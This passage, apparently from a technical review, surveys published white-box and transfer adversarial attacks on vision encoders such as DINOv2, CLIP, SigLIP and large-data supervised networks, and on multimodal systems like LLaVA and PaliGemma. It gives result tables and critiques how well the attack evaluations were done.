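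The study tested neither reason. All its ablations used the CLIP detector, and it didn't measure how smooth the loss was for any encoder. CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 also differ in their training data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective.

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2024), in *Robustness Tokens*, also tested the effect of register tokens directly by attacking all eight public DINOv2 models, which come in four sizes with and without registers. Before the researchers added their own defence, PGD reduced ImageNet accuracy to between 0.0% and 0.3% for the models without registers and between 0.0% and 0.9% for those with them. An embedding attack moved the embeddings slightly further in the models with registers, reducing their cosine similarity to the original to between 0.01 and 0.08, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 without registers.

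These results also count against the pretraining objective as an explanation, since all eight models share it. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, as in the detector study, and its overall distortion was also limited, so a larger budget doesn't explain why it was stronger.

Something about the detector or the attack therefore probably accounts for the 62%. Telling real images from synthetic ones may depend on features that are harder to change than those used to recognise objects. The attack may also have been too weak. It ran for 14 steps, about half as many as in the test of the eight models. A very confident classifier can also weaken an attack by making the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. More steps, a larger budget or a different loss would help separate these possibilities, but Musso and colleagues report no such runs for DINOv2.

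### Attacks that use the encoder's own weights

Pulfer and colleagues made the most direct comparison of DINOv2 with other self-supervised encoders. They fitted linear classifiers to 18 frozen encoders and tested them on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows four encoders of the same size, including MSN, which learns to match the embedding of a partly hidden view of an image to that of another view.

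| ViT-B encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Attack on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| DINO | 85.0% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| MAE | 71.5% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| MSN | 85.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |

DINOv2 had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest under both attacks. The attacks ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A second limit kept the overall distortion at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels, or a root mean square change of about 2.55 on the 0–255 scale. This makes the attacks considerably milder than they would be with the 8/255 limit alone. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly the same distortion with only a per-pixel limit of 3/255.

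The linear classifiers were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. MAE's clean accuracy of 71.5% seems too low for a choice among ten such distinct objects, which suggests that the classifiers could answer with any of the 1,000. If so, chance accuracy is about 0.1%, not the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and only DINOv2 fell close to chance.

Oddly, DINOv2 keeps more accuracy under an attack on the classifier than under an attack that ignores the classifier. This may be because Pulfer and colleagues define the classifier attack as one that changes the model's original answer, so it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The results fit this explanation, since among the four encoders, those with more errors on clean images have higher accuracy after the classifier attack. If so, the differences in the last column reflect clean accuracy rather than robustness.

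Pulfer and colleagues found that the attack on the classifier reduced accuracy to between 3.1% and 6.0% across all 18 encoders, with DINOv2-G the lowest. Accuracy under the embedding attack varied much more, from 0.2% for DINOv2-B to 25.2% for the ViT-H version of I-JEPA.

In a white-box comparison, the attack on the classifier reduced I-JEPA to 5.2% and an MAE of the same size to 4.9%. I-JEPA did better under the embedding attack, with 25.2% against 14.5%, but given the classifier results, this shows only that the embedding attack was less effective on it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that predicting pixels made MAE weak.

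The success of an embedding attack also depends on which layer it targets, so testing only the middle layers could make DINOv2 look more robust than it is. When an attack targeted the class token of a small DINOv2 after the sixth of its twelve layers, accuracy on the Pascal VOC dataset was 91.1%, but the same attack on the final layer reduced it to 7.5%.

### Segmentation, depth and other tasks

Developers often choose DINOv2 for tasks that need a prediction at every pixel. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues compared it with DINO on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, using a linear layer on each frozen encoder. They ran 20-step PGD attacks at 8/255, targeting either the embedding or the task directly. The table gives their results for the ViT-B encoders. Depth is measured by error, so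 lower is better.

| Task and dataset | DINO, clean | DINO, embedding attack | DINO, direct attack | DINOv2, clean | DINOv2, embedding attack | DINOv2, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, STL-10 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 20% | 0% |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 27% | 1% | 1% | 45% | 0% | 1% |
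| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45% | 6% | 6% | 68% | 3% | 0% |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56% | 6% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 1% |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

DINOv2 outperformed DINO on every task before the attack, by a wide margin in segmentation, but lost all of that advantage under the direct attacks. In depth estimation, its error was smaller than DINO's before the attack and larger under the direct attack. On STL-10, DINOv2 scored 20% under the other attack, the only sizeable score under either attack, and zero under the direct one.

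These results could overstate the problem, because a budget of 8/255 is twice the usual one for ImageNet. Belousov and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD against a small, undefended DINOv2 with a budget of 3/255, which is within the range of 2/255 to 4/255 that a meaningfully robust encoder should withstand.

| Task | Clean | PGD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, Pascal VOC | 94.89% | 0.00% |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 79.26% | 10.50% |
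| Image retrieval, Oxford buildings | 84.46% | 0.46% |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.55 | 6.41 |

The depth error is more than twice as large as in Kowalczuk and colleagues' test, despite the smaller budget. One likely reason is that Belousov and colleagues' attack maximised the reported error itself, while the earlier attack maximised a related training loss. The attacks also ran for different numbers of steps, and the two studies' depth predictors may have differed.

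DINOv2 can also fail in systems that have no trained classifier. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a method for finding defects in manufactured objects. The system stores DINOv2's patch vectors from a few pictures of normal objects. It then gives each patch of a new picture a score equal to its distance from the nearest stored vector:

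score(p) = min over m in M of ( 1 − cos(p, m) )

where p is the new patch vector and M the stored set. Patches unlike anything in M are probably defects.

PGD works poorly on this score because the nearest stored vector can change from one step to the next, which makes the gradient noisy. Khan and Krawczyk avoided this problem by training a small network to predict the distance from the patch vector and following that network's gradient. Their attack raised the scores of normal patches and lowered those of defective ones.

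With four reference pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the AUROC on the MVTec-AD dataset from 97.5% to 25.8%. At that level, the system usually gave normal objects higher anomaly scores than defective ones. The AUROC also fell from 91.2% to 24.9% on the VisA dataset and from 78.7% to 32.1% on MPDD. The attack used an approximation of the real anomaly score, so a closer approximation might do more damage.

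### Larger versions of DINOv2

In Zimmerli and colleagues' test, larger models were much harder to fool. DINOv2-G has about 54 times as many parameters as the smallest DINOv2, and their formula predicts that this difference lowers the attack's success rate by about 22 points. Size gives almost no such protection against white-box attacks. In the table below, the ImageNet figures come from the *Robustness Tokens* experiment on models without registers, and the rest come from Pulfer and colleagues' embedding attack. The retrieval score is mean average precision on the easier queries in a set of photographs of Oxford buildings.

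| DINOv2 size | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD | Imagenette, embedding attack | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 82.1% | 0.6% |
| Base | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 85.7% | 1.6% |
| Large | 85.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 87.9% | 1.0% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 85.2% | 7.4% |

The largest model stands out only on retrieval, where Pulfer and colleagues describe it as more robust, though it still lost more than 90% of its clean score. Belousov and colleagues also tested retrieval with the three smaller models at 3/255, and PGD reduced all three to 0.46%.

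A limited search found no published white-box test of DINOv3. Its largest version has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2-G, but size alone is unlikely to make it robust, since a 54-fold increase in parameters within the DINOv2 family added less than one percentage point of robust accuracy on ImageNet. DINOv3 is also trained differently from DINOv2, and only an attack on DINOv3 could show whether that affects its robustness.

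### How both findings can hold

An encoder can be stable under most changes and still be very sensitive to a few. For a small change δ, the embedding moves approximately linearly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The matrix J records how strongly each entry of the embedding responds to each of the n pixel values. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the amount by which it stretches changes in different directions, starting with the most sensitive. If δ has a fixed length and a random direction, the average squared movement of the embedding is

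E‖Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / n

An attacker who picks the direction of δ can move the embedding by a squared distance of σ₁²‖δ‖². A few large singular values hardly affect the average when n is 150,528, but they determine how far the attacker can move the embedding.

The formula doesn't describe masks and artistic styles exactly, because these changes are neither small nor random. But nobody chose them to match DINOv2's most sensitive directions. Some also resemble DINOv2's training, which hides patches and crops images. This may be why the model handles masks so well, but nothing in that training limits σ₁.

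In Belousov and colleagues' test, the harmful changes were so specific that blurring the attacked images removed most of their effect. DINOv2's classification accuracy rose from 0.00% to 88.60%, close to the 90.83% it reached on blurred clean images. The attacker didn't know about the blur, but one who did could include it when computing the gradient.

Adversarial perturbations are also specific to the encoder they were made for. Pulfer and colleagues tested DINOv2-G on Imagenette with perturbations made for each of the 14 encoders outside the DINOv2 family. Its accuracy never fell below 90%, whereas perturbations made for DINOv2-G reduced it to 3.1% or less. In the detector study, perturbations made on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time.

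Attacking DINOv2 is therefore harder without its weights, but better methods make it easier. One method, SIA, averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image. At a larger distortion of about 6.4 on the 0–255 scale, DINOv2-B kept 85.5% accuracy against ordinary PGD perturbations of iBOT's embeddings, but 39.2% against SIA perturbations. A model related to the target also works as a substitute. Perturbations that attacked the classifier on DINOv2-L cut DINOv2-G's accuracy to 56.5%.

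## How do encoders trained on images and text hold up?

Encoders trained on images and text do no better than DINOv2 against an attacker who has their weights. Ordinary CLIP models fall from more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and SigLIP fails in much the same way in the few tests run on it. Captioning encoders seem to have no published white-box tests. The rest of the evidence comes from multimodal language models, where the encoder is only one of several parts that affect the score.

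### CLIP and OpenCLIP on ImageNet

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They tested zero-shot ImageNet classifiers made from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and from two larger models in OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack's two versions of APGD, with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

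| Model | Clean | Under attack | Clean, new text encoder | Under attack, new text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

A score of zero doesn't need to be checked for gradient masking, because the attack has already found an adversarial version of essentially every image. The small temperature in CLIP's loss can make cross-entropy gradients vanish, but the attack still succeeded on these models.

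For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the text encoders with ones they had trained to resist small spelling changes. This moves the embeddings of the class prompts, and therefore the boundaries between classes, without changing the image encoder. Accuracy under attack was still zero, so the failure doesn't depend on one particular placement of the boundaries.

A model can keep some of its accuracy at this perturbation budget. The same ViT-L/14 kept 47.6% accuracy with an adversarially trained image encoder. *Battle of the Backbones* reported 28.4% for an ordinary CLIP ViT-B, probably because the model was fine-tuned and the attack was weaker.

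### SigLIP and CLIP under the same language model

*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a matched test of SigLIP. It compares four multimodal models that share a language model, Vicuna 7B, but differ in their vision encoder. In such models, a small network called a projector converts the encoder's patch vectors into inputs that the language model can process alongside the text.

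The attacker had access to the whole system and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. PGD and APGD ran for 100 steps. The table gives scores for captions on the COCO dataset and answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, FGSM | Captions, PGD | Captions, APGD | Questions, clean | Questions, APGD |
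|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 116.4 | 94.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 73.9% | 27.6% |
| SigLIP So400m | 118.7 | 94.1 | 20.5 | 7.3 | 74.5% | 30.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 64.8% | 22.5% |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 101.6 | 69.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 68.4% | 20.8% |

SigLIP scored 7 points higher than CLIP on captions under PGD, but only 1 point higher under APGD, the stronger attack, so most of its apparent advantage came from testing with the weaker one. All four systems lost more than 93% of their caption score under APGD.

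The two encoders trained with text kept slightly more than the other two. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP and SigLIP had seen a wider range of images. Other possible reasons are that text training makes an encoder's features easier for a language model to use, and that the systems using them started at least 11 points ahead on clean captions. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the order under APGD was reversed: 10.2% for both DINOv2 and the supervised encoder, 9.5% for SigLIP and 8.2% for CLIP.

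Resolution had a larger effect than the choice between CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP's caption score under the APGD attack rose from 6.3 to 12.5 when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, while SigLIP's fell from 7.3 to 6.9 when its input grew from 224 to 384 pixels. These results give little reason to prefer either training loss, because SigLIP scored higher at 224 pixels but CLIP scored higher at the larger input sizes.

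### The evidence-ladder study

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) also tested SigLIP alongside CLIP. Many attacks on these models push an image towards a piece of text, such as the name of a different object, and the attacked encoder's own similarity score is then taken as proof that the image now "means" that object. Yang and Zhou tested whether any other model would recognise the object too, rather than measuring robust accuracy.

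Their "evidence ladder" separates five claims, from lowest to highest: the attacker's intention, similarity to the target text as measured by the attacked encoder, recognition of the target by an independent model, an effect on captions or answers, and recognition by people. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. The experiments cover only similarity in the attacked encoder and recognition by an independent model.

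The attack ran for 20 steps and moved each image's embedding towards the target text and away from the text for its true class. A supervised ResNet-50 then judged the result. If m_a is the ResNet's score for class a relative to all other classes, the evidence for the target is

S = [ m_a(x′) − m_a(x) ] − average over b of [ m_b(x′) − m_b(x) ]

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, and b runs over 16 randomly chosen wrong classes. Subtracting the average removes any general disturbance that raises many classes at once. For comparison, an image that is half original and half a real picture of the target scored 5.37.

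| Encoder | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Four adversarially trained CLIP encoders | 0.28 to 0.39 | 2.31 to 3.07 | 3.29 to 4.98 |

SigLIP's results were close to the ordinary CLIP's at every perturbation budget. Perturbations made on either encoder contain almost nothing that the ResNet recognises as the target. Even at 64/255, a very visible change, the ResNet ranked the target among its five most likely classes for only 1.3% of SigLIP's images and 2.0% of CLIP's.

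Yang and Zhou warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because SigLIP also differs from the CLIP encoders in scale and training recipe. They planned this part of the study to be descriptive and set no threshold for calling two encoders equivalent. A low evidence score could mean either that the attack fooled SigLIP with patterns that other models don't respond to, or that the attack hardly worked on SigLIP. The results from multimodal models favour the first explanation, but the evidence score can't be used to tell which is correct.

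There seems to be no white-box test of SigLIP 2, the encoder that many developers now start from. It handles ordinary corruptions better than its predecessor, SigLIP. On ImageNet-C, Zimmerli and colleagues found that the So400m version of SigLIP 2 misclassified 16.7% of the images it had classified correctly before corruption, compared with 23.8% for SigLIP at the same size. For the smaller ViT-B versions, the rates were 32.5% and 37.5%. DINOv2 did even better on these corruptions but failed completely under PGD, so SigLIP 2's improvement is little reason to expect it to withstand an attacker.

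### The missing test of captioning encoders

There also seem to be no published white-box tests of CapPa, AIMv2 or OpenVision 2, and no controlled comparison of captioning with contrastive training under attack. Brown and colleagues' matched contrastive, plain captioning and CapPa encoders would suit this comparison because their clean ImageNet accuracies are within 3.4 points of each other, close enough to make their robust accuracies easy to compare.

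The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train each encoder several times from different random starts, since the differences may be small, and repeat the runs with equal batch sizes and augmentations where the losses allow it.
2. Freeze the encoders and fit the same kind of classifier to each one's patch vectors. Captioning decoders read the patches directly, so a classifier that relied on CLIP's whole-image vector would favour CLIP.
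3. Run AutoAttack at budgets from 0.25/255 to 4/255, along with an embedding attack on the patch vectors.
4. Report clean and robust accuracy at each budget, with the spread between random starts.

A captioning model can also classify images without any added classifier, by choosing the class whose description its decoder finds most probable:

ŷ = argmax over c of log p( t_c | f(x) )

This is the closest counterpart to CLIP's zero-shot test and uses the same class prompts t_c, but the attacker's gradient would also pass through the decoder. If a captioning model did well on this test but badly with a linear classifier, its good result would be due to the decoder.

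Similarly, encoders trained inside a generative vision-language model have not been compared with a matched contrastive encoder. Researchers have attacked Llama 3.2 Vision and the Qwen models only as complete systems or through the features their encoders pass to the language model.

### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attacker can ruin a multimodal model's output without running its language model. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only CLIP ViT-L/14 to run a 100-step embedding attack on its patch vectors. They then gave the attacked images to complete systems, including LLaVA-1.5, an open model that combines CLIP with Vicuna, and OpenFlamingo, which connects the same encoder to a different language model.

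| System and task | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO captions | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, COCO captions | 119.2 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, COCO captions | 79.7 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions about text in images | 37.1% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 questions | 74.5% | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, whether an object is present | 84.5 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

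The score in the last row is F1, which combines false alarms and misses. Averaged over the three systems, the attack at 4/255 cut caption scores by 94.5% and VQAv2 accuracy by 45.2%.

The effect of an attack depends on which of the encoder's vectors it targets. LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors but not the class token. At 4/255, attacking the class token left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a caption score of 25.5, compared with 7.1 for attacking the patch vectors. Attacking both was less effective than attacking the patch vectors alone, with a score of 10.5, because part of the effort went into changing the unused class token. The 2025 paper *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* extends the approach by disturbing the encoder's attention as well as its embeddings, again using only the image.

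Mei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the damage to carry over. If the projector is a matrix W and the attack changes the patch vectors by Δz, the language model's inputs change by at least

‖W Δz‖ ≥ σ_min(W) ‖Δz‖

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. This rules out a linear projector that cancels the perturbation, provided σ_min is above zero. It is a weaker guarantee than it looks. The smallest factor can be tiny, LLaVA-1.5's projector has a nonlinear layer, and a change in the language model's inputs need not change its words. The experiments are better evidence than the bound.

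Belousov and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the SigLIP encoder inside Google's PaliGemma, with a budget of 3/255 and 50 steps. They scored the captions with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations that a caption mentions.

| PaliGemma task | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (SPICE) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| VQAv2, yes/no questions | 95.9% | 82.4% | 71.0% |
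| VQAv2, number questions | 72.7% | 50.3% | 32.4% |
| VQAv2, other questions | 77.1% | 51.8% | 32.7% |

PaliGemma's caption score fell by about half under PGD, while LLaVA's fell by more than 90%. The two tests used different caption scores, budgets, numbers of steps and language models, so this gap doesn't show that SigLIP, PaliGemma's encoder, is more robust. Within the same budget, SIA cut PaliGemma's score to half of what it was under PGD, so PGD was far from the worst case.

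These attacks depend on matching the target model's encoder. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 at 16/255 and tested them on Qwen-VL, which uses a different CLIP-type encoder. Qwen-VL's caption score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2. MiniGPT-4's score fell more, from 96.7 to 55.2.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

One comparison seems to favour an encoder with much more training inside a generative model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision using 500 VQAv2 questions. LLaVA passes features from a CLIP ViT-L/14 through a projector. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger ViT-H/14 encoder and feeds image features to its language model through additional attention layers.

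| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy | LLaVA relative drop | Llama relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% | 8% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% | 10% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% | 12% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% | 23% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% | 41% | 25% |

Llama's clean accuracy in the run at 255/255 was 41.6%, and its relative drop there uses that figure.

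LLaVA was more accurate than Llama at every perturbation budget, and it lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Fox and colleagues still judge Llama more robust because it lost fewer percentage points at the largest budgets. Llama's advantage appears only at those budgets, where the perturbation is large enough to hide the picture, and even there it depends on the metric.

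The attack was also too weak to support a ranking. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the entire image, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, although true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. PGD ran for 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget. The loss formula includes the image and the question but not the correct answer, so the gradient may not have pointed away from that answer.

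LLaVA does much worse under a stronger attack. With 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's score on VQAv2 from 75.4% to 34.5%. Fox and colleagues' attack left LLaVA-1.5-13B at 79.0% with the same budget.

Llama's low clean score is another problem. Fox and colleagues measured 42.8% on this dataset, where Meta reports 75.2%, and they attribute the gap mainly to details such as prompt format and image preprocessing. If the system was already getting questions wrong for those reasons, it had fewer correct answers that an attack could change. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained a human answer or was contained in one.

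### Why the language model confounds the comparison

A language model can often answer without the picture, so a system that relies more on the question will look more robust than another with the same encoder. Many VQAv2 questions call for a yes or a no, so a guess is right about half the time, and the wording of others suggests a likely answer. Consistent with this, PaliGemma's accuracy fell much less on yes/no questions than on others. In a related finding, Mei and colleagues reported that LLaVA gave an average attention weight of 0.47 to the instruction and 0.08 to the image when answering VQAv2 questions, compared with 0.35 and 0.10 when writing captions.

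Changing only the language model can change the score more than changing the encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired the same CLIP encoder with Vicuna models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Under an APGD attack at 8/255, the larger model had a lower caption score (7.0 against 12.5) but higher VQAv2 accuracy (33.6% against 26.7%). Both differences are larger than the gaps between CLIP and SigLIP in the matched test.

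Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that adding a random sentence to the captioning prompt substantially improved captions of attacked images, even though the encoder's output for those images stayed the same. The attacker had prepared the images for the original prompt, and the new prompt gave the language model a different context for processing the damaged features.

The language model also makes the worst-case attack harder to find, as Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found with LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. A single APGD run pushes the model's output away from one human caption or answer, although the scoring accepts several. Their stronger sequence of attacks pushed the output away from several reference answers in turn, and used higher numerical precision to attack again the images on which earlier attacks had failed.

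| LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Attack sequence, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2 questions | 75.5% | 28.4% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| VizWiz questions | 43.6% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

The stronger attack removed the 26.3% accuracy that had remained on VQAv2, which had looked like what the model could score by guessing. This casts doubt on the accuracies of 21% to 30% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison of four encoders, which also came from single APGD runs. Prompt changes made only a marginal difference under the stronger attack. An attacker with access to the whole system can both deprive the language model of the picture and push it towards a wrong answer.

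Malik and colleagues conclude that the system's weakness comes mainly from its vision encoder. Their evidence is that adding random noise to the attacked image raised the similarity between its features and the clean image's from 0.53 to 0.71, and restored much of the system's performance. This shows that noise disrupts the perturbation, but it would do so whichever part of the system the attacker had exploited. Attacks that use the encoder alone also succeed, which is more direct evidence for their conclusion.

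Attacks on two systems with the same type of encoder can even suggest opposite conclusions about its robustness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make one image's embedding match that of a randomly chosen image. At larger budgets, the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on IBM's Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but only about 2% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi's encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, the same type that LLaVA uses. Malik and colleagues made LLaVA produce captions of the attacker's choice close to 100% of the time, using 10,000 steps through the whole model. The two attacks had different goals, but CLIP itself can't explain Phi's 2% rate. Possible explanations include Phi's image preprocessing, its language model or a poorly fitted attack.

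A system with two encoders can still fail when only one of them is attacked. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a system that reads both DINOv2 and CLIP features, and perturbed only the image sent to DINOv2. The caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0, even though CLIP received the clean image. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2. A real attacker would change the image for both encoders.

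### Could text supervision help in principle?

Training on captions can lead an encoder to ignore some details. Photographs of dogs with different lighting, backgrounds and camera noise may all have the caption "a dog on a beach". A loss that rewards agreement with the caption does not directly reward encoding the noise, whereas a pixel-reconstruction loss does.

But the loss measures that agreement only on the images in the training set. For a small perturbation, the loss that the attacker can reach is approximately

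L(f(x + δ), t) ≈ L(f(x), t) + ε ‖Jᵀg‖₁

where t is the text, J describes how the embedding responds to each pixel, and g describes how the loss responds to the embedding. Training on text lowers the first term. The caption also affects g, by determining which movements of the embedding count as errors. No part of the objective asks for a small J, so an encoder can match every training image to its caption and still respond strongly to tiny changes in the pixels.

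CLIP's geometry leaves little room for such changes. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the right prompt and 0.25 with a wrong one, and the two prompts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. With a temperature of 0.01, the model gives the right prompt a probability of 95% when it chooses between the two. Yet the distance from the image's embedding to the boundary is

(0.28 − 0.25) / √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.047

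which is a turn of less than three degrees. CLIP's training makes the gap wide enough for a confident answer on clean images, and the low temperature means that a narrow gap is enough.

Whether captioning would do better than matching is harder to predict. In a large contrastive batch, some of the other texts describe an image nearly as well as its own caption does, but the loss pushes the image away from them anyway. Gupta and colleagues traced part of SimCLR's weakness to such false negatives, which a captioning loss doesn't have. But a decoder that must name colours, count objects and read signs needs more detail from the encoder than picking the right caption out of a batch does, and some of that detail may be easy to disturb. The matched experiment on Brown and colleagues' encoders would show which effect is larger.

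## Does supervised training on much larger datasets help?

Supervised networks trained on more images are usually more accurate and more robust to noise and blur, but none appears to have withstood a strong white-box attack in published tests. Several papers have reported gains in worst-case robustness. Those gains mostly disappeared when researchers ran the attack for more iterations or let it change each pixel value by more than one or two 8-bit levels.

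Labelling gets harder as datasets grow. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as standard ImageNet. Google's private JFT-300M has about 375 million labels on 300 million images. Facebook used hashtags as labels for around a billion Instagram photographs, an approach called weak supervision. Developers can also use a trained network to label images, as they did with the 100 million Flickr photographs and videos in YFCC100M. They then usually fine-tune the network they train on this data on standard ImageNet, so most of the scores below are for fine-tuned classifiers.

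### Two claims from 2019

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compared a convolutional network trained on ImageNet with one of the same architecture pretrained on the Instagram photographs. The attack was PGD with a budget of 6% of each image's largest pixel value, or up to about 15/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
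| Same network, Instagram | 82.2% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Wider network, Instagram | 84.2% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| Widest network, Instagram | 85.4% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 65.3% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

The extra data seemed to make a large difference after ten attack steps, but almost none of that difference remained after 50, while the adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy. Training on the Instagram photographs had made adversarial images slower to find but had not eliminated them. Orhan concluded that the networks trained on these photographs are not truly robust.

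The extra data did help against an attacker without access to the network's weights. Perturbations made on a smaller ResNeXt lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 9.4 points and the matching Instagram network's by 3.9.

The second claim comes from *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). A teacher network is first trained on ImageNet and then labels 300 million JFT images. A student network of equal or larger size learns from both datasets, with random augmentation and random disabling of parts of the network to make its task harder. The student then becomes the next teacher. After three rounds, an EfficientNet-L2 network reached 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

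The paper reports that accuracy under FGSM rose by 11% at a budget of 2, presumably 2/255. Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 16, accuracy rose from 1.1% to 4.4%.

This result falls short of the standard for meaningful robustness. The attack budget of 16/255 is larger than the standard requires, so if the student's accuracy there were truly 4.4%, its accuracy at 4/255 would be at least that high. But ten attack steps are too few to establish the 4.4% figure, as the Instagram networks showed. Even if the figure were correct, the student would have lost about 95% of its clean accuracy.

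The experiment also can't show that more data caused the improvement, because the student was trained with both extra images and added noise. The paper tested the noise separately, but measured only its effect on clean accuracy. It also says its attack results aren't comparable with earlier ones, because it used unusually large images (800 × 800 pixels).

### The same networks at three dataset sizes

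*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) varied the amount of pretraining data more systematically. It used eight steps of PGD at 1/255 to attack ViTs and ResNets that had been pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the table, "×3" means a network with three times the usual number of channels.

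| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50 ×3 | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| ResNet-101 ×3 | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152 ×4 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |

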